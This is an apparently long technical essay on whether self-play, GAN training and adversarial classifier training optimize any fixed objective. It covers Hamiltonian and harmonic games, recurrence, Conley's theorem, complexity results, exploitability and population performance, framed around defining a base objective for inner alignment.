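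Training can still optimize something when a game fails the test. Suppose each player's chance of winning follows the Elo formula. This game has no potential, because a player's gradient shrinks as the gap in ratings grows. But each player's gradient points towards a higher rating for itself, so the sum of the ratings never falls. The negative of that sum is a *Lyapunov function*, a function of the joint state that never increases along the joint dynamics. Training does not follow this function's gradient exactly, but most people would accept that training optimizes it.

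### A game that goes in circles

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric one, so Letcher and colleagues split the Jacobian:

J = S + A, where S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and A = ½(J − Jᵀ)

If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. If S is zero everywhere, it is called a *Hamiltonian game*, after Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes systems such as frictionless pendulums. In a Hamiltonian game, the quantity H = ½‖ξ‖², which measures the size of the players' gradients, stays constant during training, as total energy does in a frictionless pendulum. The players keep moving, but always at right angles to the direction in which H increases fastest.

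The simplest example has losses ℓ₁ = xy and ℓ₂ = −xy. The simultaneous gradient is (y, −x), and the Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and 1 and −1 off it, so the game is Hamiltonian. Following −ξ means that x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from the origin then changes at the rate

2x · (−y) + 2y · x = 0

With infinitely small steps, the players keep circling the origin, the game's Nash equilibrium, without ever getting closer to it. Each player's loss rises and falls twice every time they go around.

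Real training takes steps of finite size. With step size η, the update is

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx

and the squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1 + η² each time. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the players move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). Their distance from the origin grows by a factor of √1.01 per step and reaches about 1.64 after 100 steps, or a little over one and a half turns. With steps a tenth as long and ten times as many of them, it reaches only about 1.05.

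This step-by-step process does technically optimize something, since −(x² + y²) falls at every step. But it is an odd objective, because minimizing it means getting as far as possible from the equilibrium. The result also depends on the order of the updates. If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new value of x, then x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant and the players stay on an ellipse. Neither player's loss specifies the growing distance or the ellipse.

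A small change to the losses can make the players spiral inwards. Developers often add a penalty on large parameters, like the last term in AlphaZero's loss. If we add 0.1x² to the first loss and 0.1y² to the second, the Jacobian gains a symmetric part but keeps its antisymmetric part, so the game still has no potential. With η = 0.1, however, the players' distance from the origin falls from 1 to about 0.22 in 100 steps. x² + y² falls at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function. Letcher and colleagues get a similar effect by changing the learning rule instead. Their method, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds a multiple of Aᵀξ to the simultaneous gradient. In the xy game this term points straight away from the origin, so descending along it moves the players inwards.

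Without a common function, developers lose their usual measure of progress. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same analysis, lists this among the basic problems of gradient descent in games. In a generative adversarial network, for instance, the two networks' losses are a poor guide to the quality of the images.

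### The argument from recurrence

The test for a potential only rules out functions whose gradient training follows. Circling rules out a broader class, which is any function L of the players' parameters that falls at every moment of training. Such a function would be lower after one full turn than at the start, but the players are back at their original parameters, so L must have its original value. For the same reason, no rating could rise at every step of the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

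With more parameters, the players may never return exactly to where they began. A process is *Poincaré recurrent* if, from almost every starting point, it comes back arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. The argument still works for such processes if L is continuous. Suppose L has fallen by 0.1 after some time. Everywhere close enough to the starting point, L is within 0.05 of its original value. Since L cannot rise again, the process can never re-enter that region, so it is not recurrent.

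Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, worked out when zero-sum games behave like this under the replicator equation, which also describes a common learning rule in the limit of small steps. The dynamics are recurrent if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which every strategy has a positive probability. Rock-paper-scissors is such a game. Let a self-play learner choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s against a copy of itself. Rock then scores s − p on average, paper r − s and scissors p − r, and the replicator equation gives

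dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

The product rps changes at the rate rps · [(s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r)], which is zero, so rps stays constant and the learner moves along a closed curve around the equilibrium. The learner still cycles from rock to paper to scissors, as in the earlier example, but smoothly instead of in abrupt switches.

Recurrence also occurs outside zero-sum games. In *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) build on an older theorem that every game with finitely many strategies is the sum of a potential game and a *harmonic* game. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses the players would each make by switching strategies add up to zero, whatever strategies they are using. An example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match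 and loses 1 if they differ. If both show heads, the first player would lose 2 by switching and the second would gain 2. Legacci and colleagues prove that the replicator equation, which converges in potential games, is recurrent in every harmonic game.

This argument can apply to real self-play even though a large network trained on randomly sampled games is unlikely to return to its old parameters. A base objective scores what a policy does, and many different parameter settings produce the same policy, so the argument only requires a return to an old style of play. The function that improves must also be a function of the current players, because a fuller description of the training state can include other quantities that keep rising. For example, the size of OpenAI Five's pool of past opponents rose throughout training, but nobody would call that number the objective.

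### Conley's theorem

In the 1970s Charles Conley proved a theorem in topology that seems to contradict all this: every flow on a compact space has a *complete Lyapunov function*. A flow is a continuous, deterministic rule for how a state changes over time, and a compact space is, roughly, bounded and includes its edges. The probabilities with which players choose their strategies form such a space, and the replicator equation defines a flow on it.

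Suppose a computer simulates a flow with small rounding errors, and an adversary chooses the errors. A state is *chain recurrent* if the adversary can bring the simulation back to it however small the errors must be. Two such states belong to the same *chain component* if the adversary can steer the simulation from either one to the other under the same condition. The theorem guarantees a complete Lyapunov function, which strictly decreases along the flow wherever the state is not chain recurrent. The function is constant on each chain component, with a different value for each.

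Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) use the theorem in *α-Rank* to develop a method for ranking game-playing programs. They conclude that "every game is a 'potential' game", provided we accept chain recurrent sets, and not only equilibria, as possible end points of learning. This seems to conflict with matching pennies, where learning cycles.

Let x be the probability that the first player shows heads and y the probability that the second does. The possible states form a unit square. The replicator equation gives

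dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along each of these paths. It equals 1/16 at the centre of the square, where both players choose at random, and 0 on the edges. Every path inside the square, other than the centre itself, is a closed loop around the centre. These loops lie arbitrarily close together, so the adversary can use tiny errors to move the simulation from one loop to the next, outwards or inwards, until it reaches any chosen state. The whole square is therefore one chain component. A complete Lyapunov function must be constant on each component, so in this game it is constant everywhere, and any constant function satisfies all the conditions.

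The theorem and the recurrence argument are both correct, because the theorem guarantees only that a function exists, not that it distinguishes any state from any other. In matching pennies, the claim that the players optimize a complete Lyapunov function is close to a tautology.

In other games the function is informative. In a coordination game, where both players gain by making the same choice, Omidshafiei and colleagues report that the five chain components are the four corners of the square and one mixed equilibrium. A complete Lyapunov function falls along every path from one of these points to another. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) discusses an intermediate case, a game with three strategies per player that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. It has a single Nash equilibrium, but two standard learning rules, one of them the replicator equation, settle into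 a cycle of six strategy combinations instead. A complete Lyapunov function for the replicator equation falls as the players approach the cycle and is constant once they are on it, so it can show where play ends up but does not rank the strategies that keep replacing one another there.

Even an informative complete Lyapunov function is an odd choice of objective. A base objective is supposed to explain why training favours one model over another, but we derive this function from where the training process goes, so the process is bound to score well on it.

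### Could learning always lead to equilibrium?

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove that, in one strong sense, no learning rule can lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game. They give a game for which no continuous rule has chain recurrent states that are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. If such a rule existed, its Lyapunov function would measure progress towards equilibrium.

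The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum. Its equilibria form a six-sided closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategy pairs. The loop surrounds a hole, although the space itself has none. Roughly speaking, a rule that drew every state smoothly into the loop would be like pulling a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it. This is impossible, so some starting points must lead elsewhere. Milionis and colleagues extend the result to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than about 0.09 by switching, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. This extended result also holds for a whole region of nearby games, so it does not depend on one exact set of payoffs.

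The theorem covers only deterministic rules with no memory, and some random rules do reach approximate equilibria. Exact equilibria are also attainable in almost all games. In a *nondegenerate* game, one without certain numerical coincidences among the payoffs, the equilibria are isolated points, and we can choose one and define a rule that moves every state straight towards it. But defining this rule requires already knowing where the equilibrium is.

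*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) therefore argues that the real obstacle is computation. Its results refer to three classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with their size. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. CLS, as *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) describes it, contains problems of minimizing a potential function over a continuous domain, given an efficient way to take improving steps. Computer scientists generally believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

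Biggar and colleagues call a learning rule *locally tractable* if computing one step of it takes polynomial time, even if reaching the equilibrium takes exponentially many steps. They show that the rule "go straight to a chosen equilibrium" cannot be locally tractable in all games unless P = PPAD, because anyone who could compute the direction in polynomial time could also find the equilibrium in polynomial time by searching along that line. Their most relevant theorem is that if a rule converges to equilibrium in every game, and both the rule and a Lyapunov function for it are locally tractable, then PPAD = CLS, because an equilibrium could be found by searching downhill on the Lyapunov function.

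Whether a locally tractable rule could converge without a tractable Lyapunov function remains open. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that it could not, unless P = PPAD. They also explain why this may be hard to prove. The usual strategy would be to query the rule at a limited number of states and use the results to find an equilibrium, but they show that for some convergent rules, that many queries reveal nothing about where an equilibrium is.

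All these results are about games in general. Finite two-player zero-sum games are easier, because their equilibria can be computed efficiently and modified gradient methods converge to them. But when the players are neural networks, the payoff is a complicated function of the parameters, and even a zero-sum game becomes hard. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, study a player who descends a smooth function f(x, y) while an opponent ascends it. They prove that finding a point where neither player can gain appreciably from a small change is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. The same task for one player minimizing one function belongs to the class CLS. They conclude that descent against ascent is a "pure fixed-point problem without a potential function". This is true of the class of games as a whole,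 assuming PPAD and CLS differ, but individual games in the class can still have a potential, as the game with f(x, y) = x² − y² does.

Stronger results followed within months. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even when no term in f is more complicated than a product of two variables. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026), by the same researchers, proves a bound that does not depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. Gradient descent on a single smooth function needs at most about 1/ε² evaluations to get within ε of a stationary point. With two opposed players, any method that learns about f only by evaluating it and its gradient needs a number of evaluations that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number of parameters.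 Such worst cases may be rare in practice, and a self-play program can become very strong without reaching a stationary point.

The latest result brings the topological obstacle into zero-sum games. In a game that Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, construct, each player picks a point in a cube, and the first player receives

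z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂ + ½‖z − y‖²

where z is its own point and y is its opponent's. The second player does best by copying the first. Once it has done so, the distance term has no slope, and the first player's incentives come from the other terms alone. The points at which neither player has a first-order improvement then form a loop along six edges of the cube, together with the cube's centre. Soleymani and colleagues prove that no continuous learning rule which stays put at all these points can have a function that is zero exactly there and falls everywhere else. The obstacle survives small changes to the game, provided we accept approximate solutions as the target. It doesn't apply to random updates, to rules that jump, or to rules that settle on one selected equilibrium, and most neural-network training is random. Nor does it conflict with Conley's theorem, which never promised that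 the low points of the function would be exactly the equilibria.

### Where the claim is true and where it is false

When the joint dynamics of self-play keep returning arbitrarily close to earlier states, no continuous function of the players' current state can fall throughout training. In that sense, self-play optimizes no fixed function. In the limit of small steps, this applies to the xy game, matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and harmonic games in general. Requiring the function to fall makes the claim more useful, because a constant function would always qualify if any function were allowed.

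Joint training optimizes a function in transitive games and in games that follow the Elo formula, where the sum of the ratings rises. It also does so in potential games, including those in which all the players share one payoff, and in games like the xy game with a penalty, in which the players spiral into an equilibrium.

When a game is partly transitive and partly cyclic, training can optimize a function that covers only the transitive part. One example is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, a dud that loses to the other three. If the learner plays the dud with probability d and the other moves with probabilities r, p and s, the replicator equation makes the ratio d/(rps)^(1/3) shrink as e^(−t) from any starting point where all four probabilities are positive. Training therefore lowers this function at every moment as the learner gives up the dud. But as d approaches zero, play approaches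 the endless cycle of the ordinary game, and the function does not rank rock, paper and scissors against one another. If chess has a similar structure, a program could improve for a long time and still have no fixed objective that decides between the remaining styles of play.

A function of the joint state, like p − p² in the hawk-dove game, is not by itself a base objective. In transitive games it splits into a separate rating for each player, but a shared payoff usually does not. Two drivers learning which side of the road to use jointly maximize a fixed function, the chance that they pass each other safely, but whether driving on the left is a good policy for one depends on what the other has learned.

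## Which fixed objective could replace the missing one?

Even when self-play has no potential and optimizes no function of the players' current parameters, people can still judge players by a fixed standard. A developer might measure how often a chess program beats last year's version, or how badly the best possible opponent could beat it. Such a standard can replace the base objective only if an unchanged player would get the same score at any point in training, training raises players' scores, and people can use the standard to show that a particular player is misaligned.

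### Solution concepts

Researchers in coevolutionary computing met this problem more than a decade before the term "inner alignment" appeared. Their algorithms evolve two populations at once, such as sorting programs and the lists they sort, and each population tests the other. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) explains that an individual's fitness is therefore an estimate based on a sample from the other population, which is itself evolving. *Coevolutionary Principles* (Popovici, Bucci and colleagues, 2012) describes the field as dealing with problems for which nobody knows a function that evaluates solutions, so researchers have no explicit measure of progress.

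One answer is to choose a *solution concept* before designing the algorithm. In *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019), a solution concept specifies which possible candidates count as solutions. Two examples are "has the highest average score against all opponents" and "forms part of a Nash equilibrium". Unlike a base objective, a solution concept need not rank the candidates that fail it.

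The choice of solution concept matters even for an algorithm with perfect memory. *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution* (Ficici, 2005) considers an algorithm that remembers everything it has discovered and occasionally reports the best solution so far. Whether these reports keep improving depends on the solution concept, and the one built into the conventional coevolutionary algorithm does not guarantee improvement.

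An algorithm may also implement a different solution concept from the one its designers intended. *Solution Concept* (Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining, 2017) defines the implemented concept as the set of individuals to which the algorithm can converge. If this set replaced the missing base objective, any player on which training settles would count as a success, whatever it does, and if training cycles without converging, no player would. Because the set depends only on the training process, judging whether training turned out well requires a separate standard.

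### The game reward and past opponents

The game reward is fixed, but the score a player gets depends on its opponent. To judge a player by the game reward alone, without choosing an opponent, we can only use criteria that refer to all opponents at once. *Co-optimization* (Service, 2008) defines two. Under the stricter one, a player qualifies only if it does at least as well as every other player against every opponent. No strategy in rock-paper-scissors meets this standard. Under the more lenient one, *Pareto optimality*, a player qualifies unless some other player does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Every rock-paper-scissors strategy qualifies, because a strategy's scores against rock, paper and scissors always add up to zero, so a gain against one opponent always means a loss against another.

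Pareto optimality does rule out some players in other games. If rock-paper-scissors has an added dud move that loses to the other three, Pareto optimality rules out any strategy that ever plays the dud, because replacing the dud with a random choice among the other moves would do better against every opponent. Training under the replicator equation also eliminates the dud, so in this game the criterion is fixed, training moves players towards it, and it applies to single players. But it provides no basis for choosing between rock, paper and scissors, which was the original problem with self-play.

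We can get a full ranking by choosing an opponent, or a fixed mixture of opponents, and measuring the expected return against it. Against an opponent that plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, always playing paper earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per game, which is the most anyone can earn. Choosing each move with equal probability earns 0.

| Player | Return against the 60/20/20 opponent | Return against its worst opponent |
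|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | 0.4 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.4 | −1 |
| Each move equally often | 0 | 0 |

The choice of base objective determines which player counts as aligned, even when the players and the game reward stay the same. If the objective is return against the 60/20/20 opponent, the paper player is perfectly aligned and the random player falls 0.4 short. If it is the result against the worst opponent, the random player is perfectly aligned and the paper player gets the lowest possible score, because it loses every game to scissors.

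Return against a fixed mixture of opponents has the form that the equation for θ* requires. If developers freeze the opponents and train only against them, the definition of inner alignment applies unchanged. But in self-play the mixture usually changes during training. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways of choosing it, all of which add new players to the pool. *Fictitious self-play* gives every past version the same chance of being the opponent, a variant uses only the more recent versions, and *prioritized* fictitious self-play can favour the versions that the current player finds hardest to beat.

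Suppose the 60/20/20 opponent is a pool of ten past players, six of which always play rock, two paper and two scissors. Training against the pool produces a paper player, which joins the pool, and the process repeats. Paper remains the best response until eight new paper players have joined. With nine, scissors averages 5/19 per game and paper only 4/19, because 11 of the 19 players now play paper. We could keep the original ten as the standard, but training no longer selects for success against them.

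A mixture can also serve as a standard when training never uses it directly. Yo and de Jong tested this on a puzzle small enough to list every possible test. A row of nine cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step under a rule that sets each cell's next value from the current values of that cell and its near neighbours. The aim is to find a rule that turns the whole row into whichever value was more common at the start. There are only 512 possible starting rows, so the fixed standard was the share of all 512 that a rule gets right. The baseline algorithm selected rules by this score, while four coevolutionary algorithms selected them by their results on 64 rows at a time, which evolved alongside the rules.

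In some generations, rules that scored higher by a coevolutionary algorithm's own measure tended to score lower by the fixed one. Yet for the same number of tests, all four coevolutionary algorithms found better rules by the fixed standard than the baseline did, especially early on. The most successful one rewarded starting rows for separating good rules from bad ones, as well as for being hard. A changing objective can therefore improve players efficiently by a fixed standard. In this puzzle, the standard was easy to choose because the researchers could run every test. In chess, nobody can list every possible opponent or say how much weight each should have.

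### Exploitability

Using the worst opponent avoids the need to choose a mixture. In a two-player zero-sum game with value v, the *exploitability* of a policy π is

e(π) = v − min_π′ O(π, π′)

where the minimum covers all possible opponents π′. It is how much a best-responding opponent can win against π beyond the value of the game. In a game where both sides have the same options, v = 0. For a rock-paper-scissors player that chooses the moves with probabilities r, p and s, the formula becomes

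e = max(s − p, r − s, p − r)

because these are the amounts that rock, paper and scissors win against it. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the 60/20/20 strategy has 0.4, and only the random player has 0.

Researchers often add the two players' exploitabilities and call the sum the *duality gap*. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) notes that the gap is never negative and is zero exactly when the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

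Exploitability is a fixed measure that scores single policies, so its negative could serve as the objective in the equation for θ*. But a self-play training step can raise exploitability. Suppose a learner plays rock, paper and scissors 60/20/20 against a copy of itself. Paper does best against the copy and scissors worst, so a small training step might move 5 percentage points from scissors to paper. The learner now plays 60/25/15 and earns an average of 0.04 per game against its old self. Its exploitability has risen from 0.4 to 0.45, because an opponent that always plays paper now faces scissors less often.

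Now suppose the same learner trains against its best-responding opponent, which always plays paper. Scissors beats paper and rock loses to it, so training moves 5 points from rock to scissors. The learner now plays 55/20/25, and its exploitability falls to 0.3. With small enough steps, improving against a best response is the same as lowering exploitability. Self-play differs because a copy of the learner is generally not the opponent that exploits it best.

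The difference does not disappear with more training. If a self-play learner that follows the replicator equation starts with half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, its exploitability swings between about 0.13 and 0.27 each time it circles the equilibrium.

Exploitability can also give strange results. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that finding an equilibrium is trivial if a game lets players force a tie. A player that always forces a tie has zero exploitability, so by this standard it is perfectly aligned, even though it never wins. Exploitability measures how much a player could lose to a strong opponent, but not how much it fails to win from a weak one. A developer who wants a program that beats people at poker may care more about its winnings against weak opponents.

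Exploitability is also difficult to use in practice. In a complex game, nobody can compute the exact best response, so researchers train an opponent to look for weaknesses, and its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. Outside two-player zero-sum games, a single strategy no longer has a score of this kind. The usual measure of distance from equilibrium is how much some player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs, which depends on everyone's strategies together.

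### The average player and the latest player

When self-play goes in circles, a random mixture of its past versions can still approach equilibrium. A learner that plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and so on, has an exploitability of 1 at every step. But after n steps, a player that picks one of the n versions at random before each game has an exploitability of at most 1/n. With three versions, it plays each move equally often and nobody can exploit it.

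This works partly because the payoffs are symmetrical. If rock wins 2 from scissors instead of 1, the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and the other moves a quarter each. Best responses still cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so the average player still uses each move equally often, and an opponent that always plays rock beats it by an average of 1/3 per game.

With a better learning rule, averaging works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. A *no-regret* algorithm is a rule whose average payoff eventually falls short by no more than a vanishing amount of what the best single strategy would have earned against the same sequence of opponents. Suppose that after T rounds both players are within ε of this benchmark, and let u be the first player's average payoff. No strategy could have earned the first player more than u + ε against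 the second player's past strategies. Playing against all those strategies in turn gives the same average payoff as playing against their average, so no strategy earns more than u + ε against the average either. By the same reasoning, no opponent can hold the first player's average strategy below u − ε. The duality gap of the two averages is therefore at most

(u + ε) − (u − ε) = 2ε

which shrinks to zero as ε does.

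The result does not extend to the latest player. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), no-regret algorithms such as multiplicative weights, which the replicator equation describes in the limit of small steps, converge only on average. In games that are not zero-sum, even the average converges only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a weaker target in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one strategy. This equilibrium is a distribution over combinations of the players' actions, and it does not generally give each player a separate strategy.

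Whether training in a zero-sum game lowers exploitability thus depends on what we call "the model". If the model is the average of all players met in training, exploitability can approach zero, and we seem to have recovered a fixed standard. But developers usually keep the latest parameters, which may be no less exploitable than earlier ones. To use the average, they must store the past versions and draw one at random before each game, because averaging the networks' parameters would not average their behaviour. Each version could have its own mesa-objective, so even a perfect average strategy would not show that any of the networks is aligned.

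Another option is to train one more network to imitate the average of the earlier players. Fictitious self-play in its original form makes this possible because it keeps a record of the agent's own past behaviour. The imitator is a single network that can approach equilibrium, and once the record is complete, it has a fixed base objective, which is to predict the earlier players' moves. This objective differs from both the game reward and exploitability, since the imitator's score depends on how accurately it predicts those moves, regardless of how good they were.

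Developers can also change the learning rule so that the latest player converges. In the *extragradient* method, each player takes a trial step, looks at its gradient at the trial position, and then uses that gradient for a real step from where it started. This lets each player respond to where the opponent is heading. In the game with losses xy and −xy, the real step is

x′ = x − η(y + ηx), y′ = y + η(x − ηy)

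and it multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, players that start at a distance of 1 are at about 0.61 after 100 steps, whereas ordinary gradient steps would have taken them out to 1.64. *Optimistic* gradient descent has a similar effect without the trial step. It counts the latest gradient twice and subtracts the one before it, as a forecast of the next.

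An optimistic version of multiplicative weights also converges in its latest player, but it may take a very long time. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), its average player approaches equilibrium at a rate of about 1/T after T steps, but no single number of steps is enough to bring the latest player close to equilibrium in every game. The same paper gives a general method for turning rules whose average player converges into rules whose latest player does. Even then, when a game has several equilibria, the latest strategies can get ever closer to the set of equilibria without settling on one of them, according to *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*.

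For a learner trained by one of these methods, exploitability is a reasonable substitute for the base objective, at least near the end of training. But the guarantees apply to games in which players directly adjust the probabilities of their moves, not to neural networks in general. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, a method that converges to equilibrium will produce the random player rather than the paper player, even if developers would have liked the 0.4 per game that the paper player earns against a weak opponent.

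### Population performance

Balduzzi and colleagues call the performance of an individual agent "meaningless" in a cyclic game and propose to score populations instead. Given two populations P and Q, imagine a game in which one side picks a member of P, the other picks a member of Q, and the two members play each other. The *relative population performance* is what the first side earns at equilibrium:

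v(P, Q) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ φ(i, j) qⱼ

where pᵢ and qⱼ are the probabilities with which the two sides pick their members. In a monotonic game, the sign of this number depends only on which population contains the best player, and in a transitive game the number is the difference between the two best ratings.

Letting Q contain every possible strategy gives a fixed standard. The following table shows this standard applied to a learner that goes through rock, paper and scissors in turn and keeps all its past versions.

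| Step | Latest player | Its exploitability | Exploitability of the average player | Performance of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 0.5 | −1/3 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

At step 2, the population does better than the average player because it can weight its members as it likes. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds limits the loss to 1/3. At step 4, the extra rock player makes the average player worse but not the population, because the best mixture can leave that player out. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that adding members to a population never lowers its performance against any opponent.

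Population performance never gets worse in training, as long as developers keep every past version. Coevolution researchers obtained similar guarantees with archives of past individuals. One such archive guarantees steady progress towards a Nash equilibrium in symmetric games, and *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games in which the two sides have different options. But as Yo and de Jong point out, the guarantee sets no bound on how long the archive will take to get near a solution. And it would hold even if the learner had forgotten everything it once knew, because the old versions would still be in storage.

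Some methods train directly for a better population. The *double oracle* algorithm computes the equilibrium among the strategies found so far, then adds a best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, it finds rock, paper and scissors in the same order as self-play. But it then trains against an equal mixture of all three, which no strategy beats, so it does not repeat the cycle.

Performance against all strategies reaches its maximum of 0 as soon as some mixture of the members is unexploitable, even if the population could still learn a great deal. Suppose the members of one population specialise in rock, paper or scissors, while those of another only lean towards these moves. Both populations can mix their members to play the three moves equally at random, so their relative performance is 0. But the first can win far more from an opponent that always plays rock. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore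 add a second measure, *effective diversity*, which is how much the members of the equilibrium mixture win from one another. If each such win is worth 1 in the first population and 0.25 in the second, their diversities are 1/3 and 1/12.

We can't determine from either measure whether a given player is misaligned. What a player adds depends on the rest of its population, since scissors adds 1/3 to a population of rock and paper but nothing to one that already has scissors. A player that loses badly to some opponents, and so scores poorly on exploitability, may even be the right one to add to the population. In the method that did best in the Colonel Blotto experiments, each player in the equilibrium mixture trains only against members of the mixture that it already beats or ties, which improves its strengths without correcting its weaknesses.

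### Generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the *generator* turns random noise into data and the *discriminator* estimates the probability that an item is real. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, write the discriminator's loss as

J(D, G) = −E[log D(x)] − E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real item and G(z) is what the generator makes from the noise z. In the simplest version, the generator tries to make this loss as large as possible. Its objective changes whenever the discriminator learns something, as in self-play.

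In this case there is a well-known candidate for a fixed objective. For any given generator, the best discriminator assigns to each item the probability p_data/(p_data + p_model), where the two terms are how likely the item is under the real data and under the generator. Inserting this discriminator into the formula gives

J(D*, G) = 2 log 2 − 2 · JS(p_data, p_model)

JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, if they do not overlap. So against an optimal discriminator, the generator's objective is to reduce this divergence, which depends only on the generator and never changes as a function. The divergence can also be used to identify flaws in particular generators. For example, if the real data contain all ten digits equally often and a generator draws only flawless sevens, the divergence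 is about 0.53.

Real discriminators, however, are not optimal. Fedus and colleagues tested whether training lowers the divergence in a case where the divergence should give the generator no direction to move. The real data lay on a straight line in a higher-dimensional space, and the generator could also produce only points on a line. When the generator's line starts out parallel to the real one, the two distributions do not overlap, so the divergence is log 2. It stays at log 2 if the generator moves a little closer, so gradient descent on the divergence would not move the line. GAN training nevertheless moved the generator's line onto the data.

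It succeeded because the generator had a different loss, the *non-saturating* loss −E[log D(G(z))], which most practical GANs use. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated item a 1% chance of being real. Measured against the discriminator's raw output, before it is converted to a probability, the original loss has a slope of 0.01 and the non-saturating loss a slope of 0.99. The non-saturating loss therefore gives the generator a strong signal when its output is worst. The divergence belongs to the original loss, not the one Fedus and colleagues used, so it does not describe the training most developers do.

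A better discriminator, which should bring training closer to the fixed objective, does not always improve the results. In these experiments, the non-saturating GAN did worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with one, five (the usual number) or ten. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) lists two drawbacks of treating GAN training as the minimization of a divergence: training the discriminator to optimality at every step may be impractical, and with some losses an optimal discriminator makes the generator's gradient collapse.

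The order of play also matters. The divergence assumes that the generator commits first and the discriminator then gives its best response. *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022) notes that training may instead solve the reverse problem, in which the discriminator commits first. The generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the items that the discriminator rates most highly. This leads to *mode collapse*, in which a generator turns many different noise inputs into nearly the same output. The generator that draws only sevens scores badly on the divergence but may score very well on its current objective.

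There is also more than one divergence to choose from. A generator whose line is a thousandth of a unit away from the data has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of log 2, the same as one whose line is a thousand units away. By this measure, both are worse than the generator that draws only sevens. The *earth mover's distance*, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.001 for the first line and 1,000 for the second. Another type of GAN approximately minimizes this distance, and its developers added a penalty on the discriminator's gradients for reasons specific to that type. Fedus and colleagues found that the penalty also helped the non-saturating GAN, where those reasons don't apply. This suggests that the divergence that inspired a method often doesn't explain well why the method works.

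None of these divergences can serve as a base objective for the discriminator, because they score only the generator. If a discriminator learned to recognize fakes by an irrelevant feature, such as a faint pattern in the corner of the image, we could not determine from the divergence between real and generated images whether that was a failure of alignment.

### Worst-case loss

Adversarial training of classifiers comes closest to having a fixed base objective. An adversary makes small changes to the inputs, such as slight shifts in the colours of an image, and the classifier learns to give the right answer anyway. Its *worst-case loss* is

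L(θ) = E[max_δ ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)]

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an input x with the correct label y, and δ ranges over all the changes the adversary may make. Taking the maximum removes the adversary from the formula, just as the minimum over opponents does in the definition of exploitability, so what remains depends only on the classifier's parameters. ([Minimax regret], a related standard for agents that train in environments an adversary selects, comes up later.)

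In Service's terms, this resembles *maximin*, the solution concept that selects the candidates with the best worst-case result. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) treats classifier training as a case of the same general problem, with the model's parameters as candidate solutions and the training data as tests.

The adversary here is typically a short search for the most damaging change to each training input, rather than a second network, and it starts afresh every time. If it always found the worst change, small training steps would lower the worst-case loss, for the same reason that training against a best response lowers exploitability. Training would not cycle, because the adversary would carry no strategy from one step to the next.

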